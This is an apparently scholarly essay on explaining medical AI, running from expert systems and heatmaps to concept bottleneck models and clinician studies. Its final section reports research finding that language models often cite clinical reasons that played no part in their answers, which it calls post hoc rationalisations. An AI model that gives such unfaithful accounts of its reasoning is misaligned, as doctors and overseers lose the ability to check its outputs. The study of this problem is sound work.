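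Boge and Mosig want explanations of medical AI to make claims that can fail a test. Suppose a model takes an image of a tissue sample and produces a label, such as "cancerous", and a heatmap. For Boge and Mosig, the explanation is a hypothesis that connects the heatmap with the sample, for instance that the warm areas contain tumour, rather than the heatmap itself. A laboratory can test this hypothesis on the same sample by staining for known cancer genes, or by cutting out the warm areas and looking for cancerous mutations. If it finds no tumour there, that casts doubt on both the heatmap and the model. Boge and Mosig concede that researchers have seldom tested their explanations systematically.

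A hypothesis like this is about the patient, and it can be true even if the model used something else. Suppose the drain detector comes with a heatmap that always highlights the top of the lung. If a patient has a drain and a collapsed lung, a CT scan may well find air there, and the hypothesis passes the test. Boge and Mosig would say that one test is too few, and that scientists gain confidence in a result by varying the conditions. Scanning patients who have a drain but no air around the lung would soon refute the hypothesis. That would amount to a test of dependence that uses real patients instead of altered films.

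Trust may also require more than accuracy. *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* (Herzog, 2022) follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in asking for "explicability", which combines intelligibility with accountability. Herzog expects it to help doctors in their contact with patients and, in the longer term, to benefit medical knowledge. The history of scurvy supports the claim about medical knowledge. As for patients, Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones, but people sometimes trust things that don't deserve it. A hospital can make someone accountable for a model that nobody understands, but after an avoidable death that person would have to find out what the output had depended on.

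### A recommendation to remove both breasts

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, states the two positions precisely. According to the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if someone offers the clinician a post hoc explanation of why the model produced it. According to the Validation View, a clinician is justified if the device has passed the kind of tests for safety and reliability that drugs and medical devices have to pass. Let J mean that the clinician is justified, E that the clinician has an explanation, and V that the device has passed the tests:

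Explanation View: J → E

Validation View: V → J

The two views contradict each other if any validated model lacks an explanation. But both could be false, because clinicians might need something besides validation that isn't an explanation of the model. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* takes a middle position, recommending practical, incomplete explanations together with validation in real clinics.

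Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient weigh the evidence together in light of the patient's values. Holm takes an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. The doctor can tell the patient that the model is usually right, but not why this treatment is likely to go better than the alternatives. Holm thinks that being usually right doesn't justify deferring to the model. Holm limits this conclusion to decisions that doctor and patient ought to share, and allows that validated accuracy may be enough for some others.

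The example shows that the patient needs reasons, but it doesn't show that they must be the model's reasons. She would probably ask whether removing one breast, or only the tumour, would work as well, and how likely the cancer is to return in each case. Suppose she has an inherited mutation that greatly raises the risk of a new cancer in the other breast. Her doctor can confirm the mutation with a blood test and look up the risk in published studies. She then has a good reason to consider the operation, even if the model never received her genetic results. She might find none of this information in a complete account of the model's calculations.

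If the doctor can find no reason to operate other than the model's recommendation, she and the patient need to know which factors the recommendation depends on, because those factors help them judge whether to believe it. For example, if changing the name of the referring hospital reversed the recommendation, the patient would have good grounds to refuse. They still don't need to know the network's internal steps.

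A convincing clinical reason can also be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. They could give every patient this clear reason for the operation, but trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after less drastic surgery. This case is the best argument for the Validation View, because surgeons and patients could not have found the mistake by discussing the reasons more carefully.

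Blackman and Veerapen deny that informed consent requires an explanation of the model. Doctors diagnose many diseases as idiopathic, meaning that the cause is unknown, and diagnose others by ruling out the alternatives because no definitive test exists. Patients consent to treatment after such diagnoses. Blackman and Veerapen found nothing in the literature that treats this as a problem, and they suspect a double standard. The comparison shows that patients can consent without knowing the cause of their disease. But a doctor who calls a disease idiopathic can still say what the diagnosis is based on, and a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list what the tests ruled out. Patients can question these grounds, for example by asking whether anyone checked for a thyroid problem, but a bare score from a model gives them nothing to ask about.

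Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If a doctor has other grounds for choosing a treatment, the doctor can explain those to the patient. If the doctor has none, the doctor couldn't assess the model's explanation and would have to rely on evidence that the model works. The second claim is too strong, because a doctor may know too little to choose between two cancer drugs and still know enough to see that badminton is a bad reason for choosing one of them.

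### Fitting the treatment to the patient

Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish three senses of justification. A belief has epistemic justification if it rests on good evidence or a reliable method. A decision has normative justification if it meets the relevant standards, which in medicine include fitting the patient's values. Interpersonal justification means explaining to someone why the decision meets those standards. A doctor who has known a patient for thirty years might say, "Trust me, this is the best option for you." Even if the doctor is right and the patient has every reason to believe it, Muralidharan and colleagues object that the doctor has taken over a decision that belongs to the patient.

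They think black boxes bring this problem back. Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth, six months away. An algorithm recommends palliative care, although her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy. Its developers trained it to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year of poor health for less than a year of good health. Perhaps it predicts that chemotherapy would be unbearable for Alice, or that it wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. Either prediction would give her a reason to change her mind. Or perhaps it gives discomfort more weight than she does, which would give her no such reason. Neither she nor her doctor can tell from the training goal which is the case.

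Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a better explanation of the algorithm would not settle the matter. They reserve the term "explainable AI" for high-fidelity explanations, which closely emulate how the model reached its result in the given case and similar ones. They leave open whether existing methods achieve this. Even with a perfect explanation, they say, Alice would learn how the recommendation came about, but she wants to know why it suits her. The two answers coincide only if the algorithm happens to weigh things as she does. Transparency is therefore not necessary for justification, and it may not be sufficient either.

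They propose a hypothetical "Justifiable AI" instead. A second model, perhaps a language model, generates arguments for the first model's recommendation, whether or not the first model used them. Alice reads that chemotherapy would add only six months to her life and make her moderately less comfortable. Her doctor checks this against medical knowledge. Alice answers that she only wants to live until the birth and can bear the discomfort, so she and her doctor choose chemotherapy.

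The proposal works in this example because the second model's argument leaves out nothing important. Suppose the first model had recommended palliative care because Alice's blood results resembled those of patients who died within weeks of starting chemotherapy. The second model could still produce the argument about comfort, and the doctor could still find it medically reasonable. Alice would then reject that argument and choose chemotherapy, which might kill her before the birth. Muralidharan and colleagues rely on the doctor's check, but a doctor who could spot the danger unaided would have little need for the model. They assume that the model can be reliable about the facts, but a reliable prediction doesn't help Alice if the explanation leaves it out. Their argument succeeds for the part of the decision that depends on her values, but she also needs to know what the model predicted about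 the medical facts.

They also consider whether patients would feel alienated from a recommendation if they learned it was based on something irrelevant. They reply that it would be irrational to reject the recommendation for that reason. Some people opposed slavery for bad reasons, but that is no reason to doubt that slavery was wrong. However, opponents of slavery don't rely on those people's word, whereas a patient may accept a treatment partly because a model recommended it.

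Suppose Hal and his doctor start with even odds that palliative care is better for him. They believe a model is right 80% of the time, so its recommendation of palliative care multiplies the odds by four (0.8/0.2). An argument about side effects multiplies them by three. If the two are independent, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. Hal then learns that the model based its recommendation on his badminton, which has no bearing on which treatment is better for him. He should drop the factor of four, leaving odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. He should still choose palliative care, but if the argument about side effects had been weaker, or had counted against palliative care, he might reasonably have changed his mind.

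### Dividing scarce livers

For some decisions, how the model reached its result matters even if there are good reasons for that result. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy is vital to getting the most benefit from donated livers. But a liver given to one patient can't go to another, and they argue that a fair procedure requires an explanation of how an algorithm ranks the candidates. Without one, it is hard to detect bias or hold anyone accountable. Blackman and Veerapen quote the reply that justice in health care has only ever required good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them.

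A good reason found afterwards is not enough to justify the hospital's decision. Suppose an algorithm moves Hal down the waiting list because he plays badminton, and the hospital then discovers a heart condition that would have justified the same position. Hal can still complain unless the hospital applied the same test to everyone above him. Fairness requires the hospital to judge similar cases by the same criteria, so he has a claim to know the criteria that produced the ranking. An explanation can meet this claim by correctly naming the factors his position depended on, without describing the steps inside the network.

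### Explaining the institution

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think that neither an accuracy figure nor a heatmap is enough for a doctor to decide whether to rely on a system. They propose an "institutional explanation", in which the designers say what they built the system to do, what values guided them, how clinicians took part, how well it works in practice and when somebody will check it again. They borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's comparison with surgery, where patients accept a consent form because they already trust the training, certification and oversight of surgeons. The form could not create that trust by itself.

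Theunissen and Browning's main example is a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. Doctors found this absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the prediction was accurate, because asthmatic patients received faster and more intensive care. Theunissen and Browning argue that a list of the most important factors would have named asthma and left the doctors just as puzzled. The doctors needed to know that the network predicted deaths under the usual care for each kind of patient, so that nobody would withhold that care because of a low score. This seems right, although seeing asthma on the list might have prompted someone to ask why it was there.

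An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when hospitals had little else to guide them. But they think relying on the algorithm without independent tests was no longer justified eight months later, when the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge had changed.

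They also describe a friend who had just been through gruelling chemotherapy. Staff pressed her to have another round because a model predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how the developers had trained the model, for which cancers it was most reliable, which factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. Most of this belongs in an institutional explanation, but no account of the developers' procedures would have told her which factors the model had used.

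An institutional explanation also can't include what nobody at the institution has found out. The developers of the pneumothorax network trained on ChestX-ray14 could have truthfully described its films and accuracy without mentioning the chest drains in the films, because nobody noticed the drains until a radiologist reviewed the network's errors.

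## Explanations in the form of clinical reasoning

When a doctor presents a case to a colleague, the account usually follows the doctor's thinking, from what they first suspected to what they checked and what changed their mind. Many developers want a model's explanation to take this form, because clinicians could then follow it and argue with it. But the model may have reached its output in a quite different way. Developers of medical software first faced this problem in the 1970s, when a person could still read the programs, and today's developers choose between similar solutions.

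### How doctors reason and what they write down

Clinical reasoning is how a doctor gets from a patient's symptoms and test results to a diagnosis and a treatment. Part of it is forming and testing hypotheses. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes how a pathologist does this with a tissue sample. The pathologist notes the most striking features, lists the diseases that could produce them (the differential diagnosis), and decides which further feature or test would best narrow the list. The pathologist repeats these steps until nothing useful is left to observe.

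Doctors also recognise patterns without going through a list, and they change their minds as a patient returns. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians rated the importance of a patient's earlier visits at 4.46 on average. They reported relying on explicit reasoning (3.95) only a little more than on intuition (3.62). A lung specialist with decades of experience described worrying about patients before being able to say why, based on a combination of their appearance, their breathing and how their condition was changing. Sometimes the important fact is that something has not happened, such as an improvement that treatment should have brought by then.

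Much of this reasoning never reaches the patient's record. Yi and colleagues asked physicians how much of their reasoning they consciously put into words and how much they wrote in their notes, and the two answers together averaged 3.21 out of 5. That figure can't be converted into a percentage, and it comes from a small group judging their own thinking, which people often do badly. But the physicians also said that notes record conclusions more than the reasoning behind them, and tend to omit doubts and rejected diagnoses.

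A model trained on such notes therefore learns from an incomplete record of how doctors think. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to reason like a doctor, since nobody has a full account of a doctor's reasoning. Researchers can compare a model's explanation only with what doctors say or write, which they often put together afterwards for a reader.

### Replaying the rules

An expert system is a program made of rules that engineers write after questioning specialists. One of the best known is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion. To decide whether a certain bacterium might be the cause, it looked for rules that could establish this and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed.

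In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of such systems, Southwick (1991) describes how MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. The program kept a record of the rules it had used. When it asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, and ask again to see the conclusion that rule would help reach. Typing HOW after a conclusion showed the rules that had led to it.

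Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, give an example in which a doctor asks why MYCIN decided to treat for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. The program lists three rules and shows its certainty rising from 0.29 to 0.64 and then 0.82. MYCIN combined rules that supported the same conclusion by the formula

new certainty = old certainty + s × (1 − old certainty)

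where s is the strength of the new rule. The figures fit a strength of about 0.5 for each of the last two rules, which means that each closed half of the remaining distance to 1. The doctor can also print a rule. One of the three applies to bacterial meningitis that a patient caught in hospital, if nobody has seen bacteria under the microscope, the patient is more than ten days old and there has been no brain surgery.

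This explanation matches the mechanism, the strongest grade of faithfulness, because it lists the rules the program ran. But it left out much of what a doctor would want to know. One MYCIN rule barred prescribing tetracycline to a child under seven. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the program didn't contain that fact, so replaying the rules could not reveal it. The computer scientist William Clancey discovered how common such gaps were when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. Southwick adds that a replay includes rules that programmers wrote only to make the program run faster or ask its questions in a sensible order.

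Leaving out the reason can affect treatment. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth can see that the rule should be broken when a child's life is at risk. Doctors give a related drug, doxycycline, to young children with Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which can kill. A doctor who knew only the rule couldn't tell whether this was a reasonable exception or a serious mistake. MYCIN's explanations therefore show that matching the mechanism isn't enough to make an explanation useful, at least when the mechanism leaves out the medical reasons.

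### Fitting the explanation to the reader

Wallis and Shortliffe tried to supply the missing reasons by giving a program knowledge of causes. In their example, an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones through a chain of events: certain cells break down bone, calcium builds up in the blood and then in the urine, and stones form. The system's builders gave each event a score for complexity and another for importance. Users rated their own expertise, E, from 1 to 10. The program always mentioned the two ends of the chain, and mentioned an event in between if

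E ≤ complexity ≤ E + 2, or importance ≥ E + 2

When a user with an expertise of 3 asked how the gland causes stones, the explanation was only that the gland raises blood calcium, which causes the stones. At an expertise of 6, the explanation also included the bone cells, the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. High blood calcium was now too simple to be included based on its complexity, but it stayed in because its importance was 8. Both explanations left out steps, but every step they included was in the program's own chain.

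Some of their explanations differed more from the program's reasoning. Suppose there is bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the fluid around a fetus, and the program infers that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program reasons from effect to cause, but the explanation starts with the cause. It uses a sentence that the builders had stored to describe how the breakdown of red cells releases bilirubin into the fluid, then lists other possible sources, such as the mother's blood. A doctor learns more from this than from the rule alone, including why the conclusion is uncertain, but the program had not worked through the physiology in the stored sentence.

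Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, went further and treated explanation as a separate problem for the computer to solve. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argue that a record of a program's steps suits the engineers who maintain the program, but other users often need the reasoning substantially reorganised and supplemented with further knowledge. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the program followed, from the line of explanation, which a second process builds for the reader. The second process takes some elements of the program's reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them. If the program's strategy is too complicated for the reader, the second process can substitute a simpler one.

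Wick defends this by pointing out that human experts do the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as textbook knowledge. This may be one reason their explanations are so good, but it is also one reason the explanations are unreliable reports of how they solved the problem, as Nisbett and Wilson found with shoppers.

A reconstruction can also hide a mistake. Suppose a program rules out a blood clot in the lung because a nurse typed in the wrong test result, and then diagnoses a pneumothorax. A reconstruction might attribute the patient's sudden chest pain to air leaking around the lung, without mentioning the test. Each sentence would be medically sound, but the doctor would not see the step that went wrong. A replay in MYCIN's style would have included the test result.

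Wick also sees a possible safety benefit. If a program has learned a rule from experience, the second process can try to justify that rule from medical knowledge, and may find exceptions that the program missed. A failed attempt is a useful warning, but a successful one is weaker evidence that the rule is sound, because a process that is good at finding plausible connections will also find them for some bad rules.

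### Changing the reasoning itself

Another group at Stanford, working with a pathologist at the University of Southern California, changed the reasoning of its program, PATHFINDER, so that users could follow it. PATHFINDER helped pathologists identify more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. A user entered what they saw under the microscope, and the program returned a probability for each disease and suggested what to look at next.

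It chose the next feature by calculating how much the answer would be worth. If p(i) is the probability that the feature will turn out to have value i, the worth of looking at it is

Σ p(i) × [U(best diagnosis once i is known) − U(present diagnosis once i is known)]

where U is the expected benefit to the patient of making that diagnosis. The program subtracted the cost of the test and recommended the feature with the highest result.

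This is a sound way to choose, but the questions it produced often puzzled pathologists. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) attributes this to the program comparing individual diseases, while pathologists preferred to think about groups of similar diseases and settle one question before moving on to the next. Suppose four diseases are equally likely, two of them benign (A and B) and two malignant (C and D). One test will show that the disease is A, that it is C, or that it is either B or D. Another test only separates benign from malignant. A program designed to identify the exact disease would choose the first test, because it does so half the time. A pathologist who first wants to know whether the patient has cancer would choose the second, because the first leaves that question open half the time.

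The team's 1986 paper, *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation*, had already discussed managing the complexity of the program's strategy to make it easier to explain. The later version let users choose how to group the diseases, then calculated at the level of those groups. *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1989) describes this as guiding the calculation with "strategic scripts that are familiar to physicians". When this version explained that a feature would help to tell benign from malignant disease, the explanation was easy to understand and accurately described why the program had recommended the feature.

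The change can require more tests. In the example, if one more test can separate any two diseases, the pathologist's order always takes two tests, while the other order averages one and a half. A hospital might well accept the extra testing so that its pathologists can understand and challenge the questions.

Heckerman and colleagues kept the pathologists' vocabulary and order of questions in PATHFINDER but used probability theory to combine evidence. They warn that systems that copy experts tend to copy their errors, such as forgetting how rare a disease is. At one stage, they replaced the program's method of combining evidence with a simple probabilistic one without telling their expert, who soon remarked that the diagnoses had become much more accurate. A formal comparison later confirmed this.

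The four experts also had to agree on definitions of words such as "rare" before the program could use them. Sternberg-Reed cells, for example, are large abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. One expert called them "rare" if there were one to five in a given area of tissue, another if there were one to ten. Without an agreed definition, an explanation that cited "rare" cells would have meant different things to different readers.

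These projects left developers with three designs. They can translate the model's own reasoning into clinical terms, build a separate explanation beside it, or make the model reason in clinical terms from the start. The "Justifiable AI" that Muralidharan and colleagues proposed for Alice's cancer treatment is a modern version of the separate explanation, since its second model may offer arguments that the first never used. A language model that adds written reasons to a finished score may also give reasons that played no part in producing it. The other two designs have changed more since the 1980s, because developers now apply them to models that learn from data and contain no written rules.

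### Finding the symptoms that guarantee an output

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) is a recent example of translation. It concerns critical symptoms, which are findings that let a clinician make a diagnosis without further information. Sonna and Grastien ask whether a model relies on these symptoms when a patient has them, since a model can reach the right diagnosis for some other reason.

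They use abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's output. Let x be the patient's findings, M the model and S a set of findings taken from x. Then S is an abductive explanation if

M(x′) = M(x) for every possible patient x′ who shares the findings in S

and if removing any finding from S would break the guarantee. The same patient may have several such sets.

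To audit a model, Sonna and Grastien first collect the patients who have the critical symptom. A negative result for any of them is an error. If the result is positive, the algorithm sets the critical symptom aside and checks whether the patient's other findings alone guarantee the result. If they do, it tries removing them one at a time and keeps only those needed for the guarantee. The remaining findings form an abductive explanation without the critical symptom, and the algorithm marks the case as misaligned with clinical reasoning.

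Suppose the inputs are yes-or-no findings and clinicians treat a pleural line as the critical symptom of a pneumothorax. Four models could all flag a patient who has both a line and a chest drain:

| The model flags a patient who has | Abductive explanations for this patient | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A line | {line} | Aligned |
| A drain | {drain} | Misaligned |
| A line or a drain | {line}, {drain} | Misaligned |
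| Both a line and a drain | {line, drain} | Aligned for this patient |

The audit catches the model that responds to either finding, whereas removing one finding at a time would miss it. The last model passes for this patient because its only explanation includes the line, but it fails to flag patients who have a line and no drain. The audit records those failures as errors if the data include any such patients.

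A guarantee of this kind is stronger evidence than a heatmap or a few altered films because it covers every combination of the remaining findings. Twenty yes-or-no findings allow more than a million combinations, so programs for this task generally use logical methods instead of trying each one. Some combinations may describe patients who could not exist, so a model may fail the audit because of outputs that no hospital would ever see. The guarantee also shows only what the output depends on, not the model's internal steps.

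The method also needs named inputs, because a minimal set of pixels from an X-ray would mean little to a doctor. Sonna and Grastien apply it to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health. The method can also classify a good model's behavior as "misaligned". If a patient has two symptoms that are each enough for the diagnosis, the model should respond to either one, but an audit that tests only one of them will treat this as a fault.

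The result depends above all on the choice of critical symptoms. Ideally, clinicians supply them. Otherwise, Sonna and Grastien suggest looking in the training data for properties that no healthy patient has, but they warn that such rules need careful checking. For example, if every film with a drain also shows a collapsed lung, having a drain would qualify as a critical symptom. The audit would then accept the drain detector and flag a model that responded to the pleural line.

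### Putting named findings on the path to the output

The usual way to make a model reason in clinical terms is to build a concept bottleneck model. One part of the model scores the image for each finding on a short list of named findings, such as "grey patterns", and another part works out the diagnosis from those scores. The findings are therefore a stage in the calculation, whereas an ordinary network gets from image to diagnosis through activations that have no agreed meaning.

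Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system on this principle to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They began with a list of characteristics from dermatology textbooks and checklists, ten of which point to melanoma. Fourteen dermatologists then marked these characteristics on 3,611 magnified photographs, and a network learned to detect them. The system calls a lesion melanoma if it detects at least two of the ten:

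melanoma if c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀ ≥ 2

where each c is 1 if the network detects that characteristic and 0 if not. The screen then names the characteristics and outlines where the network found them. On a test set, the system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 81%, against 80% for an ordinary network.

Unlike a heatmap, this explanation names what the network reported, such as grey patterns, and without them the system would have counted one fewer characteristic. But the explanation covers only the last stage, because an ordinary network still has to detect the patterns. Surgeons often draw in ink on the skin beside a suspicious lesion. If the network has learned to report grey patterns when ink is present, the explanation will mislead the doctor even though the rule works exactly as described.

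Less obviously, the scores for the named findings can also carry information about other things, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a chest X-ray model has a "pleural line" concept, and its diagnosis depends on that concept's exact score rather than a yes or no. A skin fold can look like a pleural line. Suppose also that among the training films with such a line, all those with a chest drain show a pneumothorax, while most of those without a drain show only a skin fold. The model would predict the labels better if it could pass on whether there was a drain, but it has no concept for drains. It can still pass this on by scoring the line 0.99 on films with a drain and 0.97 on films without one, then flagging a pneumothorax when the score is above 0.98.

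If the developers train both parts together, little prevents this. Under the usual penalty for a wrong score, −ln(score), the lower score is penalized by 0.030 and the higher one by 0.010, a tiny difference compared with the gain in predicting the diagnosis. The doctor sees "pleural line: present" in both cases, which is correct according to the annotators. But the model is now detecting drains, so it will miss an untreated patient with a real line.

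The usual test of a concept bottleneck model would not reveal this fault. In that test, a doctor corrects a finding by hand and checks whether the diagnosis changes. Here, setting the line's score to 0 removes the flag and setting it to 1 restores it, so the diagnosis appears to depend on the line. The fault shows only if someone removes the drain from the film itself. Developers can prevent this by converting each score to yes or no before the last stage, as the skin cancer system does when it counts characteristics. That doesn't help if the network reports the finding because of the ink or the drain.

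Chanda and colleagues offer some evidence that their network relied on the skin lesion rather than its surroundings. Grad-CAM gave the lesion 35.9 times as much weight as the surrounding area, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. This is encouraging because rulers and ink usually lie outside the lesion. However, the training was partly designed to produce a high ratio, since it included a component that guided the network's attention towards relevant regions. The ratio also doesn't show which feature inside the lesion the network used.

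The dermatologists who provided the findings saw the correct diagnosis first and then marked the characteristics that explained it, much as a reconstructed explanation begins from a known conclusion. One dermatologist chose "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles melanoma, for most of the moles. The system learned to give that reason too, and many of the doctors who later used the system disagreed with it.

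Doctors didn't agree much with one another either. Chanda and colleagues measured how far two sets of characteristics, A and B, overlap by

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 0.5 if two doctors each name two characteristics and have one in common. The average between pairs of clinicians was 0.28, and between clinicians and the system 0.27. The system therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed among themselves, but there was no single clinical explanation for it to match.

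A later version of the system made the link between findings and diagnosis less certain. The network had learned only from photographs with marked characteristics, which limited its accuracy on new photographs. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, therefore added an output layer and trained it on unmarked photographs as well. The explanation on the screen is still that the system predicted melanoma "because of" the listed characteristics. That is accurate if the new layer uses only those characteristics, but if it also receives other information from the network, the list again appears alongside the diagnosis and may not fully account for it.

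### What the doctors did with it

In the 2023 study by Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians diagnosed photographs without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with both the diagnoses and the explanations.

| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% |
| AI diagnosis | 72.3% |
| AI diagnosis with explanation | 73.2% |

The system's diagnoses helped the clinicians, but the further gain from the explanations was small enough to be chance. Even so, seeing the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own decisions by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. They also agreed with the system in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%. This increase could also be chance, but if it is real, the explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the system's errors.

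The 2024 follow-up had a better result. Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 photographs each, and balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the system's diagnoses alone to 82.7% with explanations as well. That is roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 36, and the increase was statistically significant. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

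Neither study can separate the effect of the explanations from that of a second look, because the doctors in both saw the photographs first with the diagnosis alone and later with the explanations. People often become more confident, and sometimes more accurate, when they reconsider a case. A fairer test would give half of the doctors the explanations first. Eye-tracking in the 2024 study suggests that using the explanations took some effort. When the dermatologists agreed with the system, their eyes stopped 16.7 times per case with explanations and 14.2 times without, though they also had more to read with explanations.

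Chanda and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of this design. A system that must work through characteristics dermatologists already know may be unable to use signs they have never noticed. The researchers accept this limitation because doctors can check familiar characteristics for themselves. Their system and the ordinary network were similarly accurate, which suggests that the limitation mattered little for melanoma, but it could matter more for a disease whose visible signs doctors understand less well.

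### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians' requests fit this design quite well. Chanda and colleagues cite a survey by Tonekaboni and others in which clinicians wanted to know which characteristics determine a model's output. An explanation can meet that request by citing factors the output depends on, without describing the network's internal steps. Yi and colleagues, citing the same work, add that clinicians want to know when to use an output for the patient in front of them.

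The physicians in the 2026 survey also wanted AI to help with work that spans months by tracking changes, summarising several visits, pointing out unanswered questions and showing uncertainty. Most explanations of medical models concern a single image or prediction, so they would not meet these requests even if they were perfectly faithful. Physicians who used AI to write notes rated how well the notes matched their own reasoning at only 2.54 out of 5. The survey included only 39 physicians, 15 of whom had never used AI-written notes, so it can't show how common these wishes are.

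Clinicians may not benefit from the information they ask for. The physicians wanted to see uncertainty, and the skin cancer system displayed it. Clinicians' average trust in the system's diagnoses was 6.95 out of 10 when it displayed high confidence and 6.96 when it did not. Their confidence in their own decisions was only about a tenth of a point lower when the system displayed uncertainty.

The lung specialist whom Yi and colleagues interviewed wanted a system that would learn how a particular physician reasons and choose its information accordingly. Such a system would probably be pleasant to use, and its explanations would seem natural. But it would also likely share the physician's blind spots, which is why PATHFINDER's designers refused to copy the way experts weigh evidence. A doctor who tends to overlook a rare disease would benefit more from a system that brought it up.

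Southwick noticed the same problem in the expert systems of the 1980s. Some explanations left users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they would need to reject it. He proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets the user act on a conclusion or refute it. By that standard, higher trust in the skin cancer system is a benefit only if doctors who see its explanations also reject more of its wrong diagnoses. In the 2023 study, doctors who saw the explanations rejected slightly fewer of them.

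## Whether a language model's stated medical reasons are the ones it used

Builders of expert systems spent years trying to make a program's explanations resemble a doctor's, but a language model produces such explanations readily. If a doctor types in a patient's symptoms, the model will name the important findings, list the diseases that could cause them, rule some out and give a diagnosis. Developers call this text a chain of thought. Researchers have tested whether its steps had anything to do with the diagnosis by altering the questions that models receive and examining what happens inside the models as they answer.

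### Reasoning that comes before the answer

A language model computes each piece of text from all the text before it, so any reasoning it writes before its answer, unlike a heatmap, becomes part of the input for that answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) says the practical purpose of a chain of thought is to give the model more room for intermediate computation, which tends to make its answers more accurate.

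A chain of thought may not report how the model reached its answer, even though it looks very much like such a report. Its steps lead up to the answer in order, and the model takes them as input, but the model also still has the question. Let q be the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer. The model computes r from q, then gives the answer a with probability P(a | q, r). The reasoning affects the answer only to the extent that this probability changes when someone alters r and leaves q alone. If the question alone settles the answer, the model could write quite different reasoning and still reach the same diagnosis.

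Sometimes a model gives its answer before its reasons, as when MedGemma answered yes and then mentioned a pleural line. Reasons that follow an answer can't have influenced it. The doctor also may not see the model's own text. Lack and colleagues point out that many products hide it and show a summary, which a smaller model may have written, or only a label such as "analysing".

### Deleting the findings that a model cites

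MedQA is a public collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers several answers. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 of these questions to six models and asked for step-by-step reasoning, a short list of key clinical concepts and an answer. They then deleted each cited concept from the question in turn and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer:

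CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of concepts that model m cited for question q, and A is the model's answer.

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what an evaluation would most likely find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone. This fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands. The model cited five concepts:

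| Concept cited | Answer after deletion |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | Same |
| Cardiac anomalies | Different |
| Maternal substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Different |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the two concepts that made no difference post hoc rationalisations.

Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when deleted, across all questions and models (the figures for the separate models average closer to 25%). The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). They call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then supply plausible clinical reasons.

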